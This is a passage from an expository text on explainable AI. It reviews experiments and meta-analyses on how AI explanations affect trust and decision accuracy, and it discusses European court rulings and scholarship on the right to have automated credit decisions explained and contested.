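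The maze experiments also show that an explanation can help people catch errors without being faithful. The path would be just as useful if the AI had found the exit by a different method. Similarly, Claude's account of carrying the 1 can help people check a sum even though Claude adds in a different way.

### Explanations and sources from language models

Language models usually explain their answers without being asked, and many add links to sources. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of both in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 American adults eight yes-or-no questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, and showed them answers from an invented language model called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation of up to 180 words, some with three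 links, some with both and some with neither.

The researchers measured reliance by how often people gave the same answer as Theta. Because half of Theta's answers were wrong, people's accuracy was the average of how often they agreed with Theta when it was right and how often they disagreed when it was wrong.

| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Own answers correct |
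|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

When answers came without explanations or sources, people agreed with wrong ones more often than right ones, probably because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers, as they had in Bansal's experiment. Sources made people agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones.

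Explanations also made people less curious. When Theta gave only a wrong answer, 65.3% of people wanted to ask a follow-up question, compared with 27.6% when it also gave an explanation.

These results fit fairly well with the view that people's reliance on an answer depends on how much effort it takes to check. Anyone who opened a link could compare the answer with a page that was usually accurate, and 45 participants wrote that they had rejected Theta's answer when it conflicted with the sources. But people clicked on a link only about a quarter of the time. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. For example, one included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which put Brazil's share at about half. People accepted wrong answers less often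 when the explanation contained a contradiction like this.

The links in this experiment were real and relevant, which users of language models can't always count on. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites research in which citations increased trust even when they gave weak support for the answer. People who never click the links can be as reassured by a bad source as by a good one.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether a model's written reasoning helps people judge its answers to problems they can't solve themselves. They asked 125 people who had finished high school to each judge whether eight answers from DeepSeek's R1 to problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam were right. Four of the eight answers were right, and participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

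| What came with R1's answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| R1's full written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In an experiment by Palod and colleagues, written reasoning raised people's acceptance of right answers by nearly 15 points and left their acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. This improved calibration, so it doesn't support the paper's conclusion that written reasoning persuades people to accept answers whether or not they are correct. The one-sided argument fits that conclusion better, since people who read it accepted more answers of both kinds. People who read arguments for and against accepted the fewest wrong answers, but with only 25 people in each group, a difference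 of about seven points could easily be chance.

None of the groups did well. People who saw the full reasoning or both sides of the argument judged 60.4% of the answers correctly, compared with 53.8% for those who saw only the answer. Guessing would have given 50%. Written reasoning doesn't necessarily make the answer to a hard problem easy to check, because the reader still has to follow the physics or mathematics.

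After each answer, participants also rated whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached it. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided arguments but only 56.5% of the full reasoning. However, a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the one-sided arguments after R1 had answered. R1 produced the full reasoning on the way to its answer, though that reasoning may not accurately record its calculations. People's feeling that they understand a system is therefore a poor guide to whether an explanation has told them how it works.

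A system can also report how confident it is. Palod and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which confidence scores helped people calibrate their trust but didn't make their decisions more accurate. If an AI is 70% confident in each of ten answers and its confidence is accurate, a user can expect about three to be wrong, but she doesn't know which three. Unless she can check the answers herself, her best options are to accept all ten or ask somebody else.

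## Pooled studies, clinicians and public surveys

Experiments on explanation and trust, such as the Dublin court study and the one by Esch and colleagues, disagree too often for anyone to rely on a single one. A meta-analysis averages the results of many studies, giving more weight to the more precise ones. The average depends less on chance and on the quirks of one task than a single result does. However, it can mix studies that measured different things, and faults in those studies carry over into the average.

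### A weak link between explainability and trust

For *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) searched three databases for research from 2017 to 2024, found 1,305 records and kept 90 studies. They pooled the correlations between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it. A correlation of 0 means two things are unrelated, and 1 means they rise together perfectly. The pooled correlation was 0.196 in their table and 0.194 in their text. They call this "moderate" in the abstract, but on the scale they use in the paper, a correlation from 0.1 to 0.3 is weak.

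The correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust is weak. Suppose we rank people by how explainable their system was, and again by how much they trusted it. With the usual bell-shaped spread of scores, about 56% of the people in the top half of the first ranking would also be in the top half of the second, compared with 50% if the rankings were unrelated.

The results also varied widely between studies, and the authors estimate that about 78% of this variation reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. From the spread they report, we roughly calculate that the true correlation in a new setting could be anywhere from about 0 to nearly 0.4. A hospital or a court therefore can't learn much from the average about how explanations would affect its own users.

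Some of this variation probably comes from what researchers counted as trust. Sixty of the studies used questionnaires, and the other 30 used methods such as interviews and observation. Atf and Lewis's definition also covers both the trust that designers gain by showing people selected data and the trust that people form after seeing everything relevant. Lakkaraju and Bastani's misleading explanations would count as a success under this definition because they persuaded law students to accept a program they would otherwise have rejected.

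A correlation doesn't show that explanations cause trust, either. Someone who likes a system may rate it as both easy to understand and trustworthy. Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly assigning who gets an explanation, but a pooled correlation combines those experiments with studies in which participants only gave ratings.

Results for doctors and nurses are mixed too. Rosenbacke and colleagues (2024), in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, found ten studies of practising clinicians published by March 2023. Explanations increased trust in five and had no significant effect in three. In the other two, explanations could raise or lower trust, depending on how complex and coherent they were. The studies also measured trust in different ways. One used radiologists' confidence as a sign of trust, and another asked 295 physicians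 in Taiwan whether they intended to use AI.

### What explanations add to performance

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 studies of explainable AI (XAI) in which people had to choose the right answer. It compared people given an AI's answer and an explanation both with people given no help and with people given only the AI's answer. Only the second comparison measures what the explanation added.

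| People with an AI's answer and an explanation, compared with | Participants | Difference in standard deviations | The average person with an explanation did better than |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with no help | 4,589 | 0.52 | about 70% of the comparison group |
| People with the AI's answer only | 7,706 | 0.09 | about 54% of the comparison group |

The last column converts the results into percentages, assuming that scores follow a bell curve, and 50% would mean no difference. Most of the improvement evidently comes from the AI's answer.

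The small remaining benefit may partly reflect bias in the studies. Haag rated each study for risk of bias, meaning weaknesses such as an unclear method of assigning people to groups. The average benefit from explanations was 0.28 in studies with a high risk and 0.05 in those with a low risk, and the 0.05 could easily be due to chance. The kind of explanation made no significant difference. The benefit was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals.

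*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) had earlier reached much the same result with less data. It found that explanations had an average benefit of 0.07 over the AI's answer alone, which was not significant. It estimated that the true effect in a new study could be anything from −0.59 to 0.74, so some explanations may help considerably and others may do real harm.

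The two analyses define an explanation differently. Schemmer and colleagues counted a confidence score as a form of explanation, while Haag counted an answer with a confidence score as an answer without an explanation. Both analyses left out tasks in which people estimate a number, such as the apartment prices in Poursabzi-Sangdeh's experiments.

An explanation can easily raise trust while barely improving decisions. Suppose a doctor and a program are each right in about 80 cases out of 100, and explanations persuade the doctor to adopt the program's answer in 20 typical cases where she would otherwise have used her own judgement. She still gets about 80 right, because the program is no more accurate than she is. If the program were right in 90 cases out of 100, she would get about two more right. To improve much more than that, she would have to learn from the explanations which of the program's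 answers to reject.

The meta-analyses can't prove that this happened, because Haag did not pool results on trust and the two meta-analyses cover different sets of studies. But the example fits the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, in which explanations tended to make people accept answers whether they were right or wrong.

### Learning from feedback

People might benefit more from explanations if they had a chance to learn how useful the explanations are. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, gathered 370 results from 106 experiments to find out when people and AI together do better than either alone. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026) reanalyzes the 74 studies in a recent meta-analysis of this question. It starts from the finding that people and AI together do not, on average,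 do better than the better of the two alone.

The reanalysis attributes this partly to how researchers design their experiments. Few experiments gave participants much opportunity to learn, for example by telling them after each case whether they had been right. Explanations were associated with the combination outperforming the better of the two when people got this feedback, and with it doing worse when they didn't.

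Feedback may help by showing people when a program tends to be wrong. A radiologist who finds out how each case ended may notice that the program is usually wrong when its explanation highlights the edge of the image, a pattern she could miss for years without feedback. The evidence that feedback helps is tentative because it comes from comparing studies that may have differed in other ways. Researchers still need experiments that vary the feedback directly.

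### Ten clinicians and a fetal scan

Averages can hide large differences between people. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues asked nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar to estimate the age of a fetus from an ultrasound image of its head. Each judged 65 images in each of three stages, with at least a day between stages.

In the first stage they worked alone. In the second they also saw a model's estimate, usually a range of about two weeks. In the third they saw the estimate and an explanation, which highlighted parts of the new image and showed similar parts of the model's training images. A sonographer might make the same kind of comparison by saying that a fetus looks like others she has seen at 30 weeks.

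| Stage | Average error | Estimates within the model's range |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 23.5 days | 35% |
| With the model's estimate | 15.7 days | 70% |
| With the estimate and an explanation | 14.3 days | 73% |

The model's estimates made a large difference, but the further improvement with explanations was not significant. With only ten people, this doesn't show that explanations had no effect. We calculate from the individual results that the true average effect could plausibly range from an improvement of 4.5 days to a worsening of 1.7 days.

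With explanations, six of the ten clinicians made smaller errors and four made larger ones, with changes ranging from 7.1 days better to 4.6 days worse. Of the two who improved by 7.1 days, one went from agreeing with the model about half the time to agreeing almost always, while the other still disagreed with it on most images. A third clinician, whose error grew by 4.4 days, stopped looking at the model's estimates and wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought".

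People who said the explanations helped them tended to improve, so they seem to have had some idea of whether they were benefiting. But nothing the researchers knew beforehand, such as age, experience or attitude to AI, predicted who would benefit, so a hospital couldn't have used those facts to decide who should see explanations.

Explanations slightly raised the clinicians' confidence in their own estimates, from 3.33 to 3.39 on a five-point scale. Agreement with the statement "I trust the algorithm" fell from 3.30 to 3.00, a drop that could be due to chance. Confidence and trust can therefore change independently, which is a problem for any review that uses one to measure the other. Over the whole study, the clinicians also became less comfortable with the idea of using such a program in their own practice.

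The model's average error on its own was 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better by copying it than they did in any stage. However, the task was unusual for them, because sonographers normally measure the fetus and compare the result with a growth chart, and they are not trained to judge its age by eye. The explanations also always came last, so some of the improvement in the third stage might be due to practice.

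### Counting studies of medical imaging

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which people judged explanations of medical images. The studies were too different to average, so the reviewers counted how many found a benefit. The table gives their counts for studies that measured an outcome directly.

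| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnosis and other decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Safety | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

These results look much better than Haag's, but counting studies gives a study of three doctors the same weight as a study of ninety. Of the 51 studies, 33 involved ten clinicians or fewer, and the largest, with 118 participants, didn't test medical experts. The reviewers rated about 60% of the studies at high risk of bias and only eight at low risk.

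The 23 positive results for decisions are also less impressive than they seem, because some of those studies compared having an AI and its explanation with having no AI at all. Jin and colleagues, for example, asked 35 neurosurgeons to grade brain tumours from scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% when they worked alone and 88.5% with an AI's prediction and a map of the parts of the scan that had influenced it. Ud Din and colleagues count this as a positive result. But the neurosurgeons had already reached 87.7% with the prediction alone, and the extra 0.8 points were not significant. When the map led them to change a decision, the change was wrong 31% of the time.

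Few researchers tested safety, meaning whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong answers. In one experiment, ten clinicians accepted a program's answers 86% of the time, although the researchers had deliberately included cases it got wrong. In another, 28 clinicians assessed possible breast cancer using a program that gave increasingly detailed explanations. The extra detail made the program harder to understand, had no effect on trust and made their diagnoses less accurate.

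The review left the largest relevant experiment out of its main count because people had designed the explanations by hand. The experiment covered 2,760 decisions by 92 radiologists reading mammograms. Neither heatmaps nor heatmaps with added figures made the radiologists less likely to follow wrong suggestions.

Ud Din and colleagues are more hopeful about explanations that make doctors compare alternatives. In a study of ten clinicians, arguments for and against a diagnosis improved accuracy and how closely trust matched correctness. In another study, 16 clinicians saw similar past cases, and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. Haag found no advantage for examples across a wider range of tasks, so the gains in these small studies may be due to how the researchers presented the examples, or to chance.

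Clinicians' own reports can't safely replace testing. In a study of 27 ophthalmologists, participants often overestimated how well they understood an AI's output. Yet a quarter of the research in the review consists of surveys that only collect clinicians' opinions.

### When two explanations disagree

Different methods can give different explanations of the same output, as the gradient, the Shapley values and the counterfactual did for the signature form. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) asked seven doctors and seven nurses in Australian intensive care what they thought of such differences. The interviews used a prototype that warns staff up to eight hours before a patient is likely to deteriorate.

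The researchers showed them two patients, with two explanations for each alert. Each explanation listed the three factors that had supposedly contributed most. For the first patient, the top factor in one list was the vital sign that later triggered the hospital's ordinary alarm, and the other list left it out. For the second patient, both lists included the right vital sign but ranked it differently.

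The clinicians were not very concerned about the disagreements, as long as the alert was accurate. They saw the alert as a prompt to examine the patient, and some pointed out that different pieces of evidence often lead to the same conclusion. Six raised the view that accurate predictions matter more for trust than accurate explanations. A senior nurse said she would take an alert seriously even if the explanation was "not that great".

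This makes sense for an alert that sends a nurse to the bedside, who can then measure the patient's blood pressure and breathing. It would be riskier for a program that recommends a drug, because a doctor who chose the treatment to fit a wrong explanation could harm the patient. One senior doctor made a similar distinction, and would trust the tool to list which patients to see first but not to choose drugs or doses.

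Every alert in the scenarios was correct, so the interviews don't show how the clinicians would react to a false one, though they warned that too many false alarms would erode their trust. People may also act differently on a busy ward than they say they would in an interview. The clinicians thought explanations would matter most to junior staff and when a tool was new, and less once people had seen how often it was right. If so, their trust would eventually depend mainly on the tool's record, as defenders of tested reliability recommend.

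### How close the studies come to routine care

Much of the research on clinicians' trust takes place in real clinics but doesn't test a working system. In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 HIV care providers in South Carolina, who tried a mock-up showing risk levels for three patients. The researchers had filled in those levels beforehand instead of running the model. The providers' comments can help designers, but the study could not show whether they would have relied on the model appropriately.

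Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, had psychologists at a Danish online clinic use a working pilot model on invented patient records. The psychologists liked seeing how uncertain the model was and which of a patient's questionnaire answers counted for and against each prediction. They would trust it only for low-risk work, such as screening patients before an interview, and they wanted continuing evidence of how well it performed.

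Ud Din and colleagues identify four studies that tested explanations in real or nearly real clinical work. In one, clinicians at six hospitals found explanations of fetal scans useful in about three-quarters of cases. In another, a program that explained its readings in real time improved the grading of narrowed neck arteries at three centres.

In the clearest case of routine use, in 2020, Carlile and colleagues put a program for detecting COVID-19 pneumonia into an emergency department. The program marked suspicious areas on patients' chest X-rays with a heatmap. According to Ud Din and colleagues, the 45 physicians did not change their diagnoses, although the model was very accurate. The physicians received the predictions and heatmaps together, so this result can't show what the heatmaps contributed. But it suggests that benefits in an experiment may not carry over to a busy department.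 None of the 51 studies followed clinicians long enough to show whether they learned when to trust a program, and hardly any measured patient outcomes.

### What a public survey could show

Public surveys can reach thousands of people who will never take part in a clinical study. They can measure both how many people use AI and how many say they trust it.

It is hard to tell from a survey whether understanding AI leads people to trust it. Suppose 60% of those who say they understand how AI works also say they trust it, compared with 40% of everyone else. Understanding might have increased their trust, but there are other possible explanations. People who use AI often may become both more familiar and more comfortable with it, and people who already trust it may be more willing to read about it. Asking the same people again a year later would show which changed first, though something else,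 such as a new job, could still have caused both changes.

The answers also depend on what people mean by understanding. Many will think of how AI works in general (the transparency of principles), and few will have tried to find out why a system made a particular decision about them. If ophthalmologists overestimate how well they understand an AI's output, members of the public probably do too. A survey could check this with a few factual questions.

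People may also trust a system for reasons unrelated to how it works. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna in which local residents helped develop a tool for calculating their carbon footprints. The residents appreciated the detailed explanation of the tool's data and calculations, but this explanation made little difference to whether they wanted to use it. They trusted the tool largely because they believed that researchers had made it rather than a company seeking profit.

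## What European courts accept as an explanation

People usually can't opt out of a credit score, even if they don't trust it. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically rated her as a poor risk. The customer, called CK in the court papers, wanted to know how the agency had reached this result. Her case led to *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), in which the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) had to decide whether a company explains a decision by disclosing the mathematics behind it.

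### The ten-euro phone contract

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person subject to an automated decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give this information to CK, a woman the company had scored. The company went to court, arguing that it had told her enough and that the rest was a trade secret. It had given her a score and said that certain social and demographic data had received "equal weighting". In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that this was too little for CK to understand how the company had arrived at her score.

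The company provided nothing more, but the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had done enough. CK sued again, and the Vienna Administrative Court asked an expert what the company should hand over. The expert listed the personal data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had given CK for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check this information.

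The Vienna judges had good reason to want Dun & Bradstreet's information checked. The company had told CK that her credit standing was very good, but the assessment behind the refusal had found that she couldn't be relied on to pay even €10 a month. A clear explanation of the good score would not have explained the refusal.

### What the Court of Justice decided

On 27 February 2025, the CJEU ruled that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to produce the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so the company can't just send her a complex formula or a detailed description of every step in the calculation. The judges added that a complicated calculation doesn't excuse a company from explaining it.

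The judges reasoned mainly from what the information is for. The GDPR also allows people to contest a fully automated decision and give their own view of it, and the judges said people can't make full use of these rights unless they understand the reasons for the decision.

By this standard, the signature office could not answer an applicant by sending her its nine weights. It would have to explain both its rule and its decision in her case (which signature was missing), since the CJEU describes "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of its result. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued in 2017 that the GDPR contained no right to have a specific decision explained, but the Court has now decided otherwise.

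An office with a large network couldn't give that answer, because nobody there would know the rule. But the judges also said that in a case like CK's, a national court could find it sufficient for the company to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, and a company can find one by changing the inputs and running the network again. So a company may be able to satisfy the law without anyone understanding how its network works. However, the CJEU did not say that a counterfactual is always enough. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that the Vienna court still has to decide CK's case.

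The words "actually applied" in effect make faithfulness a legal requirement. If the Vienna court confirms that CK's two results differed, Dun & Bradstreet must explain how it reached the one that led to the refusal. But the CJEU did not require the company to give CK enough information to verify the explanation herself. The Vienna judges had warned that if people couldn't check, companies could give them false information and the right would be useless.

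Their worry seems justified. Lakkaraju and Bastani's misleading explanations of the bail program were short and easy to understand. They would break the CJEU's rule because they didn't describe what the program had applied, but a defendant couldn't tell that from reading one.

If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data, it must give the information to a data protection authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. The CJEU also ruled that EU law doesn't permit Austria's general rule denying access when a trade secret is at stake.

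### Germany's SCHUFA judgments

In many cases, a credit agency calculates the score but a bank decides whether to lend. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the CJEU ruled that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if the bank relies heavily on it. Otherwise, the agency could have said that it hadn't made a decision, and the bank could have said that it didn't know how the score worked.

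Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied these rules on 21 October 2026, in four cases brought by people who wanted SCHUFA to explain their scores. *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) describes the written judgments. In 2023, SCHUFA had sent each of the four a letter listing the data SCHUFA held on them and the scores it had passed to businesses over the previous year. The letter also gave a risk rating for each type of data, such as past payment defaults, recent credit applications and the length of the person's credit history. It did not explain how SCHUFA combined these ratings into a score.

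The Higher Regional Court in Dresden had ruled partly in the claimants' favour. The Federal Court set aside those parts of its rulings and sent all four cases back to Dresden, so SCHUFA won its appeals. Hesse (2026) notes in *SCHUFA vor Gericht* that SCHUFA doesn't have to provide any more information for now.

The court's reasons were much less favourable to SCHUFA. If a score decided whether a business would deal with someone, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed the ratings against each other. It can't refuse with a general claim that this would reveal a protected algorithm. The judges also named six appeal courts that had demanded too much proof from consumers. The Dresden court must now examine each score separately, and the claimants must rewrite two requests that the judges found too vague.

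This standard, too, covers both the particular decision and the principles, because the ratings describe one person and the weighing describes the system. It suits a model that rates each type of data separately and adds up the results, but is less suited to a deep network. There, the effect of one type of data can depend on all the others, as it does in the signature network, so no single figure for that effect would be right for everyone. A company could give figures that hold only for one applicant, but those would depend on the comparison it chose.

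The judges also doubted whether the right to an explanation covers SCHUFA's "base score", which SCHUFA calculates only for consumers themselves. Someone who wants to understand her base score before applying for a mortgage may therefore have no right to an explanation. In the commentary *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("Transparency only when it hurts"), Hubrig (2026) writes that the judgments received little attention because SCHUFA is already replacing its old scoring model. Hubrig thinks that dismissing them as outdated would be a mistake and that they set a dangerous course.

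### What newer EU laws add

The GDPR right applies now, but only to decisions based solely on automated processing. Under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, people can also ask for an explanation when a high-risk system supports a decision. According to *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026), the organisation using the system must give the people affected "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

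The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring that can deny people a loan as a high-risk use. One reason it gives for the law is that "it is often not possible to find out why" a system made a decision. cdbf.ch's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a Swiss legal commentary on CK's case, suggests the ruling could help courts interpret Article 86 of the Act.

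The EU revised the AI Act's timetable in 2026. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, from 2 December 2027, banks and insurers must assess how their high-risk systems affect people's fundamental rights. Article 86 is a separate provision, so the date from which people can rely on it may be different.

When a lender uses automated processing to assess whether a borrower can repay a loan, the revised Consumer Credit Directive lets the borrower ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, give her own view and have a person review the decision. Member states had to put the directive into national law by 20 November 2025 and must apply it from 20 November 2026. The Bundestag's committee report on the German bill, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026), is dated 15 April 2026, so Germany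 missed the first deadline.

### Understanding a refusal and showing that it was wrong

All these explanations are supposed to help people challenge decisions, but Stewart (2026) points out in *Beyond Explanation* that a person may understand an explanation perfectly and still be unable to contest the decision. For example, a lender might tell an applicant that it refused her because of her short credit history and high debts. She still can't check whether the lender assessed her history correctly, try out other figures or compare herself with similar applicants.

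Stewart collected 168 legal disputes about algorithmic decisions in 19 countries and recorded how much evidence the challengers had obtained about the system. Of these disputes, 120 had ended. A win could be a judgment, an official finding or a settlement of at least $50,000.

| Evidence the challengers obtained | Won | Lost | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10 | 9% |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 97% |
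| Full | 45 | 6 | 88% |

The six cases lost despite full evidence were all against online platforms. The evidence didn't help because an American law, Section 230, protected the platforms from liability.

Stewart accepts that the gap between 9% and the other two figures almost certainly reflects which disputes reach court and doesn't show that access to evidence causes people to win. The partial-access category also partly measures how strong a case was. In borderline disputes, Stewart counted access as partial if the challengers could make a specific, testable claim, such as that a system penalised applicants over 50, and people with a strong case can do this more easily. Stewart also classified all the disputes alone, and 17 of the 28 in which challengers had no access to evidence were still undecided.

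Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) reach a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. They distinguish contesting a decision from seeking recourse, which means finding out what to change to get a better decision next time. A loan applicant who seeks recourse accepts the refusal and might pay off a debt before she applies again, while one who contests it believes the lender was wrong about her.

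Counterfactuals are much better suited to recourse than to contesting a decision. Suppose a lender tells an applicant that she would have got the loan if she had earned €50 more a year. She may reply that two such similar people should get the same answer. Even if she is right, this shows only that one of the two answers is wrong, and the wrong one could be the approval. The difference may also be justified, as when a lender refuses someone aged 17 and accepts someone aged 18. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that even when a counterfactual conflicts with a correct intuition, it reveals only that the model makes an error somewhere near the applicant's case. They show the same for LIME and for a method that lists facts sufficient to fix the decision in similar cases.

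### Evidence that could overturn a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues instead look for evidence that should persuade a lender by the lender's own standards. The simplest kind is a factual error. Under the lender's short formula, our applicant scored 13 because of a missed payment. If another customer missed that payment, her correct score is 18, which is above the threshold, and the lender can hardly refuse her without doubting its own formula. To find such an error, she needs to see the data the lender used. The CJEU says the GDPR gives her this right, separately from the right to an explanation. She may also need to run the model with the corrected data to learn whether the error affected the decision.

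Another kind of evidence is disagreement about one person among equally accurate models that differ only in arbitrary choices, such as the random starting weights. Suppose a lender trains 100 such models, and 60 refuse an applicant while 40 approve her. Whichever decision is correct, at least 40 of the models are wrong about her, so a model picked at random has at least a 40% chance of being wrong.

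The models' disagreement shows that the outcome depended on an arbitrary choice, which seems a good reason for a person to look at her application. But it doesn't mean that her refusal has a 40% chance of being wrong, because if refusing her is correct, all 60 models that refused her are right.

People may also have evidence that the model never used. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of a student accused of cheating, who could produce handwritten notes, early drafts or a document's version history. A program that uses only the final text can't take these into account, even if it works as intended. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, with the best possible predictions, using additional evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. In practice, lenders rarely have a model that can process whatever an applicant sends in, so a person has to read it.

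They argue that the GDPR already gives people some right to all this evidence, and that explanations alone should not count as an adequate effort to comply. That goes further than the CJEU, which accepted that a counterfactual might be enough to meet the duty to inform. Courts could accept both views if they treat informing people and giving them a real chance to contest a decision as separate duties. But the CJEU said that people need the information mainly to contest the decision, so a company would be in a weak position if nobody could use its information to do that.

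### The case for counterfactuals

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, ask whether a person has enough evidence to demand a review of a decision. This is a lower standard than that of Freiesleben and colleagues, who ask whether she has enough to overturn it. By the lower standard, counterfactuals can be very useful. They are easy to produce, don't require anyone to look inside the model, and rely on a kind of reasoning that children develop between the ages of about five and twelve.

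Counterfactual explanations are most useful for challenging discrimination. If a company tells a rejected job applicant that he would have been interviewed if he had been white, he has a strong reason to demand a review, and he doesn't have to show that he was the best candidate. Freiesleben and colleagues set such ethical objections aside and consider only whether the lender's prediction was mistaken. This difference explains much of the apparent disagreement between the two papers.

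A counterfactual is sometimes only part of the evidence. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder and was turned down for low-skilled service jobs after taking personality tests. Behm would first have to show that better test results would have got him an interview. He would then have to show that his illness had lowered his results and was irrelevant to the work. Reports from his earlier jobs could help with this second step, but an explanation of the model could not.

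The company usually chooses which counterfactual to give. It could truthfully tell the rejected applicant that he would have got an interview with one more internship, and leave out that he would also have got an interview if he had been white. The advice about internships is useful for his next application, but it can hide the best reason for contesting this rejection.

A rule that companies must disclose every relevant counterfactual would quickly become unmanageable. A model might reject a black woman, a white woman and a black man but accept a white man with the same record. Checking race and sex separately for the black woman would miss this. Two characteristics with one alternative each give three combinations to check, and ten give 1,023.

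Huang and Grote would let people choose their own counterfactuals and test them on the model a limited number of times. Stewart proposes a similar right, and Freiesleben and colleagues also want people to be able to try alternative inputs. Such tests would not reveal everything. A lender that never records race can't run its model with a different race, even if the model uses postcodes as a proxy for race. But an applicant could try a different postcode, and she wouldn't have to trust the lender's choice of explanation.

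The limit on the number of tests matters to companies because anyone who saw the scores of three well-chosen imaginary applicants could work out all the numbers in our lender's formula. A large network would be much harder to copy, but its owner might still worry about competitors, or about people using the tests to learn which false answers would get them a loan. For high-risk decisions, Stewart suggests that licensed representatives could run the tests on people's behalf.
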